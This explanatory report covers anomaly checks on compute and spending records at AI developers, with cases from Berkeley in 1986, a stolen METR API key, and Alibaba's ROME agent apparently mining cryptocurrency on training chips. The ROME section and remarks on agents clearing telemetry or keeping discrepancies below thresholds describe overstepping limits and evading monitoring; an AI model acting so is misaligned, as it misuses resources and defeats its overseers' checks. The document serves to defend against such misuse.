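# Anomaly detection on compute and spending records at AI developers

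## How a check against an expected figure works

Anomaly detection on compute and spending records is a way to find misuse of an AI developer's computers or money from records the developer already keeps. Someone works out what an amount should be, compares it with the recorded figure, and investigates if the difference is too large. Auditors have long tested company accounts this way, and the same arithmetic applies to accelerators, the specialised chips used to train and run AI models.

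The misuse takes several forms. Unauthorised compute use is the use of a developer's chips or model access without approval from anyone entitled to give it. In a rogue internal deployment, AI agents (programs in which a model chooses and carries out actions) run on the developer's own systems without human knowledge or permission. In a diversion of funds, money leaves the developer for a purpose or recipient other than the one recorded. Each uses up something that somebody counts, so it may leave a trace in a total even when no single entry looks wrong.

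The expected figure is what a recorded amount should be, computed before anyone looks at that amount. The difference is the recorded amount minus the expected figure. If the size of the difference exceeds the threshold, someone must investigate. Precision is how close the expected figure normally comes to the recorded amount when nothing is wrong.

### The records, and who can alter them

| Record | What it holds | Who can alter or delete it |
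|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler log | Who ran which job, on which machines, and when | Cluster administrators |
| Chip telemetry | How heavily each program used each accelerator | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine |
| Power readings | Electricity drawn by a rack, a hall or a building | Facility staff for the developer's own meters; the utility for the supply meter |
| API token meter | Tokens (pieces of text) that each account sent to a model and received from it | Engineers who run the serving and billing systems |
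| Cloud invoice | Charges for rented machines | The cloud provider; the developer's staff can change only their own copy |
| Ledger and payment records | Purchases, payees, amounts and the accounts they belong to | Finance staff and management for the ledger; the bank for its own statement |

A record's value as evidence depends on the last column. A record is independent if the person or system under scrutiny cannot alter it, so the same record may be independent of one suspect but not of another.

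Slurm is a common job scheduler, a program that assigns computing jobs to machines and logs them. According to *Accounting and Resource Limits*, a manual from SchedMD, the company that maintains Slurm, even the basic log holds each job's name, user, machines, start and end times and exit status. An administrator can choose whether entries go to a plain text file or a database, turn off the storage of job records altogether, and set the age at which the database deletes old ones. An ordinary researcher can't do any of these things. Records can also be lost by accident, because if the database service stays down long enough, the queue of waiting entries fills up and Slurm begins to drop them.

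Chip telemetry is easier to lose. NVIDIA's programming manual *Accounting Statistics* describes per-process usage figures held in the driver, the software through which a machine controls its chips. The feature is off by default and switches off again when the driver unloads. Its buffer has a fixed size, so records of new processes overwrite old ones. Clearing the figures or disabling the feature requires administrator rights. A developer that wants to use these figures as evidence therefore has to copy them frequently to a separate server that the machine's users cannot write to.

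### Whom the check may have to catch

An outsider with a stolen password or key has its owner's rights, and the outsider's jobs appear in the log under the owner's name. Unless the owner is an administrator, the outsider usually cannot remove those entries, and most internal records stay independent of the outsider.

Employees can tamper with records in different ways, depending on their roles. A researcher can give a compute job a misleading label, a cluster administrator can delete the job's entry, and someone in finance can approve an invoice for goods that never arrived. Employees also know what a normal week looks like, which an outsider has to guess.

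An AI agent normally has the permissions of the account it runs under. If these include administrator rights on a machine, the agent can clear that machine's telemetry as easily as a person could. It can also start jobs at any hour and in large numbers, so a monthly check may come too late to stop it.

This check is hardest to apply to the company's own managers, because they can instruct staff to change any internal record and they approve the budgets and plans from which an expected figure might come. Only records held outside the company, such as bank statements, cloud provider invoices and utility meter readings, are independent of them. Someone outside the company also has to make the comparison, since managers can ignore an alarm that reaches only them.

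### The auditor's procedure

Financial auditors face all of these parties except the AI agent, and their rules describe the method in detail. The US standard on the subject is *AS 2305*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress established to oversee the audits of public companies. Auditors call the method a substantive analytical procedure. The alternative is a test of details, in which they examine individual transactions. In the PCAOB's example, comparing total salaries with the number of staff may point to unauthorised payments that a test of details might miss because each payment looks proper by itself.

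An invented cluster makes the steps concrete. It has 10,000 accelerators. An accelerator-hour is one AI chip reserved or running for one hour, so a week of 168 hours contains 1,680,000 of them. In a normal week scheduled jobs take up 1,500,000, maintenance takes 60,000, and the remaining 120,000 are idle. (Slurm can print a similar breakdown. The manual page that Ubuntu distributes with its version of Linux lists a report that divides a cluster's time into allocated, down, planned down, idle and planned.)

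The auditor first needs a link between the amount under test and some other data. The PCAOB suggests earlier periods, budgets and forecasts, other figures from the same accounts, industry data, and non-financial information such as production statistics. The link has to be plausible, meaning there is a reason for it, because data can appear related when they are not. It also has to be predictable. The Center for Audit Quality (2024), which represents US auditors of public companies, gives the simple example of interest expense, which equals the interest rate times the outstanding debt. The auditor can confirm this link by reading the loan agreement.

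For the cluster, approved project plans are used to predict hours of use. The link is plausible because every job should belong to a project, but how well plans predict use is more doubtful. The PCAOB notes that relationships are more predictable in a stable environment, and sometimes less predictable when they are subject to management discretion. Research computing is probably more like discretionary spending than interest on a loan, because a promising result can redirect thousands of chips within a day.

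The expected figure is the sum of the approved plans, which comes to 1,500,000 accelerator-hours for the coming week. *Analytical procedures*, a guide from the accountants' professional body ACCA, says the prediction may also be a percentage, an approximation or just a direction. The source of the inputs matters more than how exact the figure is. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether the data came from outside the company and, if not, whether the people who supplied it were independent of those responsible for the amount under audit. In the cluster, the plans should therefore come from whoever approves projects, and the actual hours from telemetry that the project teams cannot edit.

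Suppose the errors in past forecasts for the cluster have a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 16,800 hours, which is 1% of capacity. A threshold set at three standard deviations is then 50,400 hours, equal to 300 accelerators running all week.

For auditors, the PCAOB bases the acceptable difference mainly on materiality, meaning how large an error would matter to someone who relies on the accounts. The auditor must also allow for several small errors that add up to a large one. A threshold set this way can conflict with one chosen to suit the forecast. If 100 accelerators in the wrong hands would be serious, a threshold of 300 is too high even if it suits the forecast well, and the developer needs a better forecast or a different check.

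The check compares the busy hours shown in telemetry with the expected figure, here 1,500,000. If telemetry shows 1,530,000 hours, the difference is 30,000 hours, or about 179 accelerators for the week, and no action is required. If it shows 1,560,000, the difference is 60,000 hours, or about 357 accelerators, and someone must find out why.

To investigate a difference from the expected figure, the PCAOB lets auditors reconsider how they formed the expectation and ask management for an explanation, which other evidence should ordinarily support. Without an explanation, the auditor must run further tests to decide whether the amount is wrong. The Journal of Accountancy has warned that a plausible but incorrect explanation from the client can lead an auditor to do costly and unnecessary work, and that a tight time budget may leave other explanations unexplored. If a team using the cluster said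 that a training run had crashed and had to be restarted, the investigator would look for the crash in the machine logs before closing the matter.

Auditors do not always meet this standard. The PCAOB (2024) reported that its staff had seen expectations too imprecise to reveal a difference. Erica Williams, then the board's chair, added in *Chair Williams' Statement on Proposal To Replace Standard on Substantive Analytical Procedures* that some auditors had never determined how large a difference would require investigation. An auditor who sets no threshold in advance can explain away any difference.

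These findings were part of the case for a new standard, which the board proposed on 12 June 2024 to replace a text that had changed little since 1989. Among other changes, it would have capped the threshold at "tolerable misstatement", roughly the largest error that the auditor can accept in one account. The Center for Audit Quality opposed the cap, arguing that auditors often combine the procedure with other tests or apply it to separate parts of an account, and that a higher threshold may then be appropriate. In its *PCAOB Consultation* (2024), the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) considered the cap in line with best practice.

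The PCAOB has not adopted the proposal, so the old text of AS 2305 remains in force. In May 2026 the PCAOB's new leaders dropped nearly all the rule-writing projects they had inherited, as Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026) reported. In late November 2026 the agenda in the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* listed no project on substantive analytical procedures.

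### Why the expected figure must not come from the company's own amount

The proposal would also have banned circular auditing. An audit is circular when the auditor derives the expected figure from the amount being tested, or from information based on that amount.

A check cannot detect an amount that should not be in the record if its forecast starts from the actual figure. Suppose the correct figure is T and the record also includes an extra amount m, so the actual figure is T + m. An independent forecast gives T + e, where e is the forecast's error. Subtracting it from the actual figure leaves m − e, so a large enough m stands out. A forecast that starts from the actual figure gives T + m + e, and subtracting that leaves −e, however large m is.

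An analyst could innocently make the check circular by adding up all the jobs in the cluster's scheduler log, calling the sum the expected figure, and comparing it with the weekly total from the same log. The two figures would match every week, even if the log included an intruder's jobs. A rolling baseline, which is an expected figure continually recomputed from recent behaviour, is partly circular because any misuse in that recent behaviour is then counted as normal.

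A recorded figure can influence the expected figure even when no formula links them. The Journal of Accountancy cautioned auditors against letting unaudited balances influence the expectations they form. An analyst who has already seen a recorded figure of 1,560,000 may find reasons to forecast something close to it, such as 1,550,000.

Both accountants' bodies supported the aim of the ban but feared that its wording would also rule out legitimate inputs. For example, the Center for Audit Quality would allow an auditor to predict interest expense from a debt balance that the lender has confirmed, or this year's payroll from the current headcount and last year's audited cost per employee. These inputs also come from the company, but they are not derived from the amount being tested.

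ICAEW argued that operational data is a powerful check on financial data, because a business could not function without it and fraudsters find it much harder to alter. That argument only partly applies to AI developers. A scheduler with false information about which chips are free would soon disrupt everyone's work, but an administrator can delete entries from the log of jobs that finished last month without disturbing anything running now.

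### Forecast, reconciliation and ratio check

The procedure described so far forecasts one figure, and the threshold has to allow for the forecast's error. Two other kinds of check use the same records differently.

Reconciliation matches two records of the same thing item by item, without using a forecast. For example, one can compare the scheduler's list of jobs with the processes that telemetry found on each chip. A process with no matching job is worth investigating even if it used only one accelerator for one hour, which is far too little to show up in a check against a forecast for the whole cluster. For spending, the two records are usually the ledger and the bank statement.

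Reconciliation does not catch an intruder who submits a job through the scheduler under a stolen name, because the job appears in both records and they match. Mismatches can also have innocent causes. SchedMD notes that where jobs may share the same resources, recorded time can easily exceed actual use, and that Slurm's database log may then contain the message "We have more allocated time than is possible."

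A ratio check tests whether two figures that should move together keep their usual proportion. The PCAOB's comparison of salaries with staff numbers is one example. A developer could run a similar check on the chips that serve its customers. If they normally produce two million tokens per accelerator-hour and the figure falls to 1.8 million, a tenth of their time may be going to other work. The check doesn't require predictable demand, which makes it useful at a fast-growing company. But a new model or longer prompts could also lower the ratio. The check also can't detect misuse that raises both figures in proportion, as when someone uses a stolen API key to send ordinary requests that the token meter counts.

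### Precision, false alarms and finer breakdown

A check with a threshold of 300 accelerators can miss a larger theft or detect a smaller one, because error in the forecast can hide a theft or exaggerate it. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero, the chance of an alarm in any one week is as follows.

| Unauthorised accelerators, running all week | Accelerator-hours | Chance that the difference exceeds 50,400 hours |
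|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16,800 | 2% |
| 200 | 33,600 | 16% |
| 300 | 50,400 | 50% |
| 400 | 67,200 | 84% |
| 500 | 84,000 | 98% |

Taking fewer than 300 accelerators usually sets off no alarm in a given week. Over ten weeks, however, somebody who takes 200 every week has about an 82% chance of setting off at least one alarm, if weekly forecast errors are independent. For somebody who takes 30, the chance is about 3%. A cumulative check, which tests the sum of differences over many periods, is better suited to small, steady losses.

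Lowering the threshold catches smaller discrepancies but causes more false alarms. At three standard deviations, counting differences in both directions, a cluster where nothing is wrong produces a false alarm about once in 370 weeks, or seven years. At two standard deviations, the threshold falls to 200 accelerators and false alarms come about once in 22 weeks.

The rarer misuse is, the larger the share of alarms that are false. If somebody runs 400 unauthorised accelerators in one week out of every thousand, about three alarms in four are false at the higher threshold. At the lower one, there are nearly fifty false alarms for each real one, and an investigator who has closed forty of them will probably not spend much time on the next. Crashed runs and deadlines also make very large forecast errors more common than the bell curve predicts.

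A better forecast lets the check detect smaller anomalies without raising more false alarms. The PCAOB explains that greater precision narrows the range of expected differences, so a large difference is more likely to reflect a real error. If the cluster's standard deviation fell by half, to 8,400 hours, the three-deviation threshold would also halve, to 150 accelerators. Precision is hard to measure, though, because it requires a run of weeks in which nothing was wrong, and the developer cannot be sure which weeks those were.

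Often the simplest improvement is to divide the figure into parts. The PCAOB advises that monthly amounts generally work better than annual ones, and comparisons by location or line of business usually work better than company-wide ones. This is partly because opposite errors can cancel out in a total. If one team finishes early and leaves 40,000 chip-hours unused while an unauthorised job consumes 40,000, the cluster's total is exactly as expected. Separate figures for each team would show the shortfall and lead someone to ask how those hours were used.

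Checking groups of accelerators separately also makes smaller misuse detectable. Suppose the cluster is split into ten groups of 1,000 accelerators whose forecast errors are independent and equally large. Each group's standard deviation is then 16,800 divided by the square root of ten, or about 5,300 hours, and three standard deviations equal about 95 accelerators. Misuse confined to one group can therefore be detected at less than a third of the size previously needed. Ten checks produce ten times as many false alarms as one, but raising each group's threshold to about 115 accelerators restores the original rate.

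Checking over shorter periods helps detect bursts in the same way. A thousand unauthorised accelerators running for one day use 24,000 hours, which the weekly check would normally miss. If errors are independent from day to day, a daily check has a threshold of about 19,000 hours, and the burst exceeds it.

Checking each group separately works less well when teams lend each other chips. The loans create forecast errors that cancel in the total but not within each group, so the error in a group's forecast may be much larger than 5,300 hours. The group checks also miss misuse spread evenly over all ten groups, because 300 accelerators become 30 in each, well below the 95 needed for detection. A developer would therefore benefit from keeping the check on the total alongside the group checks. The Center for Audit Quality expects that, with detailed enough data, such a procedure may be nearly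 as precise as a test of details.

All these probabilities assume that the difference arises independently of the check. That is true of a crashed training run, but a thief may take the threshold into account. Adaptation is a change in behaviour or records by the monitored party that keeps the difference below the threshold. It becomes possible once that party can learn or guess roughly where the threshold lies and can influence either the actual or the expected figure. Similarly, managers who override a company's normal controls can adjust the books until the relationships under analysis look right, and for this reason the PCAOB considers analytical procedures alone poorly suited to detecting fraud.

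## Stolen computing time: Berkeley in 1986 and METR in 2026

Theft of computing time by an outsider ought to be one of the easier kinds of theft to catch, because the thief usually cannot rewrite the victim's accounts. In 1986 staff at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, a research institute in California, discovered an intruder through a 75-cent error in their computer accounts. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, lost model access worth about $600,000 over three weeks before it noticed anything wrong.

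### The 75 cents at Berkeley

In August 1986 the astronomer Clifford Stoll was looking after some of the laboratory's computers. The laboratory billed its users for computer time and kept the accounts with a program its staff had written. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) recounts that the program could not balance its books because someone had created a new account without a billing address. The paper does not give the size of the discrepancy, but Stoll put it at 75 cents in interviews in 1989, including one on C-SPAN's *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989).

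In effect, a record of the time each account had used did not match a record of whom to bill. Every account should have appeared in both, so the charges for time used should have equalled the total of the bills. When one account has no billing address, the two totals differ by exactly the charge for that account's time.

The expected difference was therefore zero. Legitimate use raises both totals by the same amount, so this held however busy the month was. If the laboratory had instead compared the month's charges with a forecast accurate only to within $20, it could not have distinguished the 75 cents from forecast error.

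Stoll was suspicious because the gap was so small. "If it had been $1,000 off, I wouldn't have thought anything of it," Stoll told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring*). On C-SPAN, Stoll said that a $10,000 error in a chequebook is probably a simple slip, while a 75-cent error is hard to explain and worth exploring. That reasoning only works where the books normally balance to the cent. An auditor using a materiality threshold would have ignored a 75-cent discrepancy.

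The FBI also declined to pursue the case. When Stoll called its Oakland office, the agent asked how much money the laboratory had lost, and the conversation ended once Stoll answered. He found that police agencies were generally fairly uninterested until a victim could put a figure on the loss. The original difference was a good sign that something was wrong, but a very poor measure of the loss. Under Californian law, the intruder was eventually liable for more than $100,000 for computing time, network time and the cost of the pursuit.

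### From a discrepancy to an intruder

The accounting error was one of two clues that led staff to the intruder. They deleted the faulty account and might have left it there. But soon after the error appeared, the National Computer Security Center, a US government body, wrote that someone from the laboratory had tried to break into one of its computers. Staff then caught somebody with a system manager's powers trying to modify the accounting records. In the popular version of the story, the 75-cent error alone led to the discovery, though the warning might have done so by itself a little later.

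Once the intruder had those powers, the computer's own records were no longer independent of him. Staff captured every keystroke on printers and recorders attached to the incoming lines, outside the computer, where even a system manager could not see them. This precaution mattered because the intruder switched off accounting and audit trails wherever he could. At the University of Bremen, he disabled the accounting and then used the university's network links to reach computers around the world.

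The laboratory chose to watch and trace the intruder, which took nearly a year. Alarms on the incoming lines paged an operator when the name of an account he was known to have stolen appeared. The first trace led through a dial-up port in Oakland to a modem at a defence contractor in Virginia, and later ones led to Germany. His connections were too short for technicians to find the individual telephone, so staff planted fake documents about the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile defence programme. He spent more than an hour reading them, and the technicians completed the trace. By then Stoll and colleagues had watched him attack about 450 computers and enter more than 30. In March 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times, a West German official announced the arrests of three hackers who had allegedly sold military passwords and codes to the Soviets.

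The intruder could have avoided this mistake by stealing an existing account. Stoll observed that the intruder usually preferred to steal accounts that nobody was using, apparently because he thought this less likely to attract attention. He was probably right, because an old account already has a billing address, and the theft is discovered only if the person who receives the bill queries it. The laboratory later deleted expired accounts and abolished shared ones, which left fewer accounts that an intruder could use unnoticed.

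The intruder tried to enter hundreds of internet computers, and most of the other sites noticed nothing or did nothing. Only five sites contacted the laboratory to report an attempt. Stoll thought that these intrusions probably differed from others only in that somebody had noticed and documented them. The Berkeley case shows that an exact check can catch a tiny theft, but not how often such thefts go undetected.

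### Three weeks at METR

METR (2026) published its own account of the second theft. In March 2026 an attacker obtained one of its API keys through a researcher's application that was accidentally open to the internet. An API key is a secret string that identifies a customer to a model provider, so anyone who holds it can send requests at that customer's expense. The stolen key gave access only to publicly available models. Over three weeks the attacker used credits worth about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day. Infosecurity Magazine pointed out in *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* that the model's developer had granted the credits free of charge, so the $600,000 is their commercial value and METR lost no cash.

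METR gave three reasons for not noticing. Its staff were used to heavy usage, because evaluations consume many tokens. A burst of rate-limit errors can mean that somebody else is using up a customer's allowance, because providers cap how many requests a customer may send in a given time and refuse any above the cap. But METR's staff had also become used to odd rate-limit and API errors while working with models before their release, and many of those errors did not reflect high usage.

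The second reason was that METR's internal usage dashboard did not show some users the data on rate-limited requests, even when such requests were occurring. A researcher who wondered whether an error was spurious might not have been able to tell from the dashboard.

Finally, METR was not paying for the tokens, so no bill would arrive and no budget would run out. At the time, METR also had no way to set a spending limit on keys of this kind, so the attacker could continue until somebody asked where the tokens were going.

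METR did eventually question the usage. It says it recognised that the large increase "was not part of an evaluation", and then located the compromised machine. It does not explain what prompted the question. The increase had been large enough to see, and METR settled the matter by comparing it with the list of work it was actually doing. This was a rough reconciliation, which METR could have carried out in the first week.

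METR revoked the researcher's access, replaced the credentials and told the AI company concerned. A security consultancy, Calif, checked the findings, and METR found no compromise beyond the one key. METR then added spend alerts to keys where possible, began monitoring for unusual key usage, and extended its logging of API use. It also clarified its rules on putting METR credentials on outside machines, introduced a security review for applications that researchers make public, and worked to eliminate "noise" alerts.

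A spend alert fixes the third problem more directly than the first. It assigns a notional price to free credits and notifies someone when a key has used too much, but somebody still has to decide how much is too much for a key that may legitimately run a large evaluation next week. The key also keeps working until someone responds to the alert, whereas a spending limit cuts it off.

### Alert fatigue

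The habit that METR described resembles alert fatigue, in which people receive so many alarms that they stop examining them properly. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on the teams that monitor company networks, formally defines alert fatigue using measures such as the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision and the share of harmless alerts that analysts label as malicious. Fatigue emerges when one or more of these measures exceed what the site will tolerate.

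*Cutting the Fuse* (2025) puts a typical company's security centre at over 17,000 alerts a week, or about a hundred an hour, and counts more than half of them as false. The survey cites a measurement at one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. These figures come from different places and are probably based on different definitions of a false alert. If the 0.01% rate held at a centre with 17,000 alerts a week, though, fewer than two of them would be linked to a true attack.

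METR's staff learned the same lesson from rate-limit errors, although these were not security alerts raised by a detector to warn of theft. Someone who has seen a hundred such errors with no cause behind them will reasonably assume the next one has no cause either. At Berkeley the accounts usually balanced, so a mismatch was unusual enough for someone to spend three days on it.

Suppressing noisy alerts is sensible, but it can hide real incidents. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) examines repositories of detection rules, where exclusions that suppress false positives accumulate and persist. If METR had suppressed rate-limit errors before March because most of them were spurious, it would have hidden one of the few visible signs of the theft. A safer rule would check each error against the key's recorded use. The error is probably spurious if the key has little recorded use, but it deserves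 a look if use has just risen tenfold.

### Whether anyone had to pay

A small company that did have to pay learned of a similar theft much sooner. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup* describes a firm of three developers in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month on Google services. On 11 and 12 February 2026, someone used its Gemini API key to make requests costing $82,314. That is about $41,000 a day, not far above the rate at METR, but the theft lasted two days instead of three weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reported that one of the developers, writing on Reddit in "a state of shock and panic", feared bankruptcy.

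Besides getting a bill, the startup normally spent so little that two days of theft equalled 38 years of its usual spending, which almost any threshold would have caught. METR had neither a bill nor a low, steady baseline, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each one mattered. Having to pay also didn't protect the startup, because the charges had accumulated before it could react.

The defence contractor in Virginia is a counterexample, because it had detailed bills from an outside company but tightened access to its modems only after the Berkeley staff had alerted it. Its itemised telephone bills listed hundreds of short calls all over the United States, which the intruder had made through the modems in search of other computers to enter. A bill like this gives someone a reason to check, but it doesn't show who made each call.

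Free computing can also be charged to an owner's account. LBNL, as the Berkeley laboratory is now known, has three types of account on its Lawrencium cluster: a free annual allocation for the laboratory's lead researchers, one for researchers who have bought hardware for the cluster, and one for those who buy computing time. METR had not set aside an amount for each purpose, which it could have done in tokens as easily as in dollars.

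Responsibility in the METR case was also split, between METR and the developer that supplied the credits. The developer presumably had a complete count of requests made with the key, but had no reason to know which evaluations METR was running that week. METR knew which evaluations it was running but could see only some of the requests. Either could have checked the requests against the evaluations if the other had shared its information.

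### Can exact matching work at modern scale?

One objection is that Berkeley's method does not suit a modern AI organisation. A laboratory that billed a modest number of users could expect its books to balance to the cent, but an AI organisation may have thousands of keys and jobs, and nobody can predict its usage exactly.

The prediction is unnecessary, however. NERSC, the US Department of Energy's supercomputing centre at the same Berkeley laboratory, charges every job to one of the user's projects, in hours instead of money. The charge is

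hours of running time × number of nodes × priority factor × machine factor,

where a node is one of the computers that make up the supercomputer. A job that holds 100 ordinary nodes for five hours at normal priority therefore costs its project 500 node-hours. NERSC finalises the accounts once a day and restricts users whose only project has run out of time. For jobs on its accelerators, NERSC's *Iris for Users* requires users to name the account explicitly, because the system sets no default. New York University has a similar rule, and according to NYU's *Slurm Accounts* a user without an active account cannot submit jobs to its cluster at all.

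A hypothetical evaluator shows what matching adds for API use. Suppose it uses an average of $500,000 of model access a week, with a standard deviation of $150,000 because large evaluations come and go. An alarm set at three standard deviations goes off when weekly use is more than $450,000 above the average. If forecast errors follow the bell curve and are independent from week to week, a thief who takes $200,000 a week, the average rate at METR, has about a 5% chance of setting off the alarm in any one week and about 14% over three weeks.

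Now suppose the evaluator's software logs every request it sends, and someone compares this log with the provider's count. Retries and requests sent around midnight might make the two differ by about $5,000 in a normal week. The thief's requests appear only in the provider's count, so they raise the difference to about $200,000, 40 times its usual size, regardless of how many evaluations were running.

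This works only if all legitimate use passes through software that logs it. The METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud machine, and the organisation's logs may not include legitimate requests from such a machine. METR's new rules on outside machines therefore help with accounting as well as security.

The objection is stronger for small mismatches. With thousands of keys, discrepancies of 75 cents would appear every day, and investigating each one would cause the fatigue described above. Even Berkeley had trouble matching its records. Stoll found the accounting files misleading because the system clocks had drifted by several minutes, and the clock on the local network's log was wrong by several hours.

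But an amount that is slightly off is a different problem from an item that matches nothing. Checks on amounts need a tolerance, which has to grow with the organisation. An organisation of any size should have no keys in use without an owner and no jobs without a project. Berkeley's alarm was of this second kind, because the fault was an account with no payer, and the 75 cents was what that account had used.

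Checking only who owned each key would not have caught the theft at METR, because the stolen key belonged to METR's general account and a researcher was using it legitimately. The check would also have needed a purpose and an amount for each key, ideally approved by someone other than the person using it. This would add friction, which METR deliberately keeps low for researchers who handle less sensitive material, and exploratory work often has no plan to compare usage with.

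A small allowance for unplanned work would preserve much of that freedom. If the key had carried an allowance of $1,000 a week, a thief spending steadily at METR's average rate would have used it up in under an hour. The same allowance for everyone would be too small for some researchers and too large for others. The network company Cloudflare addressed this problem in 2026 with thresholds for each user.

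NERSC's system also has gaps. Projects with no time left may still submit low-priority jobs to a queue called "overrun", where the charging rate is zero. A check on charges alone would miss a theft there, just as METR missed one when it had no bill to check, so the centre would also have to count raw hours.

Matching also does not verify that a job does the work it was submitted for. NERSC charges for the nodes that a job reserves, whether or not the job uses them, so a job that reserves 100 nodes and runs on one is charged for all 100. The charge would be the same if the other 99 were running work that the project had never approved.

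## An AI agent that mined cryptocurrency during training: Alibaba's ROME

Researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba were training ROME, an AI agent for multi-step coding tasks, on their own servers when they found that some of the chips reserved for the job were mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked the agent to do this. Mining means running repetitive calculations to earn digital coins, so it turns chip time almost directly into money.

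*Let It Flow* (2025), a long technical report on ROME by Weixun Wang and colleagues, describes the incident in a few paragraphs amid its discussion of training methods. They uploaded the report on 31 December 2025, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, and revised it in January, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. The incident drew wide attention only in March 2026.

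### From a firewall alert to an agent

Alibaba trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task and receives a reward if its work passes the tests. The training software then adjusts the model to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Each attempt, called a rollout, takes place in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can run code.

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of traffic from the training servers that broke security rules, including signs of cryptocurrency mining and unauthorised connections. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. The team compared the times of the alerts with its system telemetry and training logs. The traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running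 code, and the model's logs contained the commands that had led to it.

METR similarly traced its stolen credits by comparing its usage with the evaluations it was running. Alibaba's comparison was more precise because it matched individual alerts to individual episodes. The alerts were also probably independent of the agent, since a firewall managed by the cloud provider normally sits outside the machines it protects.

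The firewall could flag the mining because mining normally involves communicating with other computers. An agent that used the same chips for something self-contained, such as running another copy of a model, might have caused no unusual traffic. Wang and colleagues wrote that their first signal did not come from training curves, the charts researchers use to track a run's progress. They did not say whether the curves looked normal or nobody had checked them for lost computing time.

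### What the researchers did not establish

The researchers observed that the alerts coincided with the agent's commands, but they inferred the cause. They described the behaviour as "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning, but reported no experiment to test this, such as running the same tasks on the model before and after that training. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked the incident to an old warning that AI systems with very different goals may all seek resources. Live Science considered the trigger for the mining unclear, which fits the evidence better.

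They also don't say how many chips, accelerator-hours or episodes the incident involved, or what it cost. They say that mining diverted computing power from training and raised operating costs, but not whether the loss was a few minutes on one chip or a noticeable share of the run. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that neither Alibaba nor the research team immediately responded to its questions.

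Readers on the forum LessWrong raised further doubts. A comment in *sfv's Shortform* suggested that the agent might have installed a malicious software package, because the outside connection would have been far more useful to a human attacker than to an agent already inside Alibaba's systems. The logs described in the report also fit this explanation, since packages are installed by running a command. In *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, a commenter pointed out that the report describes the incident in its part on preparing training data. The model responsible might therefore have been one of the stronger models that produced examples for ROME to learn from, although the report refers to reinforcement learning.

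The same discussion quotes a later post on X, which a commenter attributed to Alibaba. According to the post, a model was assigned to investigate abnormal processor use on a server and decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner as the suspicious process. It adds that monitoring caught this immediately and that everything stayed inside an isolated sandbox. This is hard to reconcile with the report, in which the team first suspected an intruder, the violations recurred over several runs, and the behaviour went outside the intended sandbox. *ROLL*, Alibaba's page for ROME's training software, lists Taotian Future Living Lab as a co-developer, and the X account's name, FutureLab2025, resembles the lab's. That makes the attribution plausible but doesn't confirm it. If the post is accurate and describes the same incident, the loss of computing time may have been trivial.

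### Why a busy chip reveals little

A utilisation meter typically shows the share of time a chip spent running any program, so an hour of mining registers as fully busy, just as an hour of training does. If the chip would otherwise have been idle, mining raises utilisation, which a manager might see as an improvement.

If every job on a cluster runs a known program, telemetry that lists each program separately could reveal a miner. But ROME's task was to install, write and run software, so the researchers could not easily have listed every legitimate process in advance.

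Useful output per accelerator-hour is a better measure, both for training and for serving customers. In training, the output can be training steps completed or tokens trained on. If 5% of every chip's time goes to mining, the ratio falls by 5%.

The definition of useful output needs care. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of speeding up reinforcement learning, counts only "real" tokens per second per chip, leaving out padding, the filler that software adds to make texts equally long. If padding counted, a change in how the software groups texts could raise the apparent output and hide a drop in real output.

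Token counts also can't be compared between models. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of Romanian language models trained on four NVIDIA H100 chips. The smallest model processed about 664,000 tokens a second and the largest about 45,000, but the smallest used only about an eighth of the chips' theoretical capacity.

Model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU, adjusts for the size of the model. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula as

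MFU = tokens per second × FLOPs per token ÷ the hardware's peak FLOPs per second.

Training takes about six FLOPs per token for each parameter, an adjustable number in the model. The model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition when it processes a token, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. The guide adds a term for attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves this term out because it was only about 2% of the total in the main training run. For a check on misuse, using the same formula for the expected and actual figures matters more than including this term.

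Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) measures output, despite its name. Its numerator comes from the number of tokens the model has processed, so mining doesn't raise it, however busy the miner keeps the chip.

ROME has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for any one token, so each training token takes about 18 billion FLOPs. Suppose such a model trained on the chips used for Beam, which can perform 2,250 trillion FLOPs a second, and reached Beam's steady MFU of 21%. Each chip would process 26,250 tokens a second. If mining took 5% of each chip's time, the rate would fall to about 24,900 tokens a second and MFU to just under 20%.

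### A 5% loss against normal variation

A fall in MFU from 21% to 20% matters only if MFU normally varies by less than that. Beam's average was 18% when its developers included the slow periods after restarts. That 14% fall had an innocent cause and was nearly three times the effect of the miner, so a check has to treat restarts separately. It also has to compare a run with its own history rather than with a general standard. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends an MFU above 40%, and by that standard Beam's steady rate would look like a large theft.

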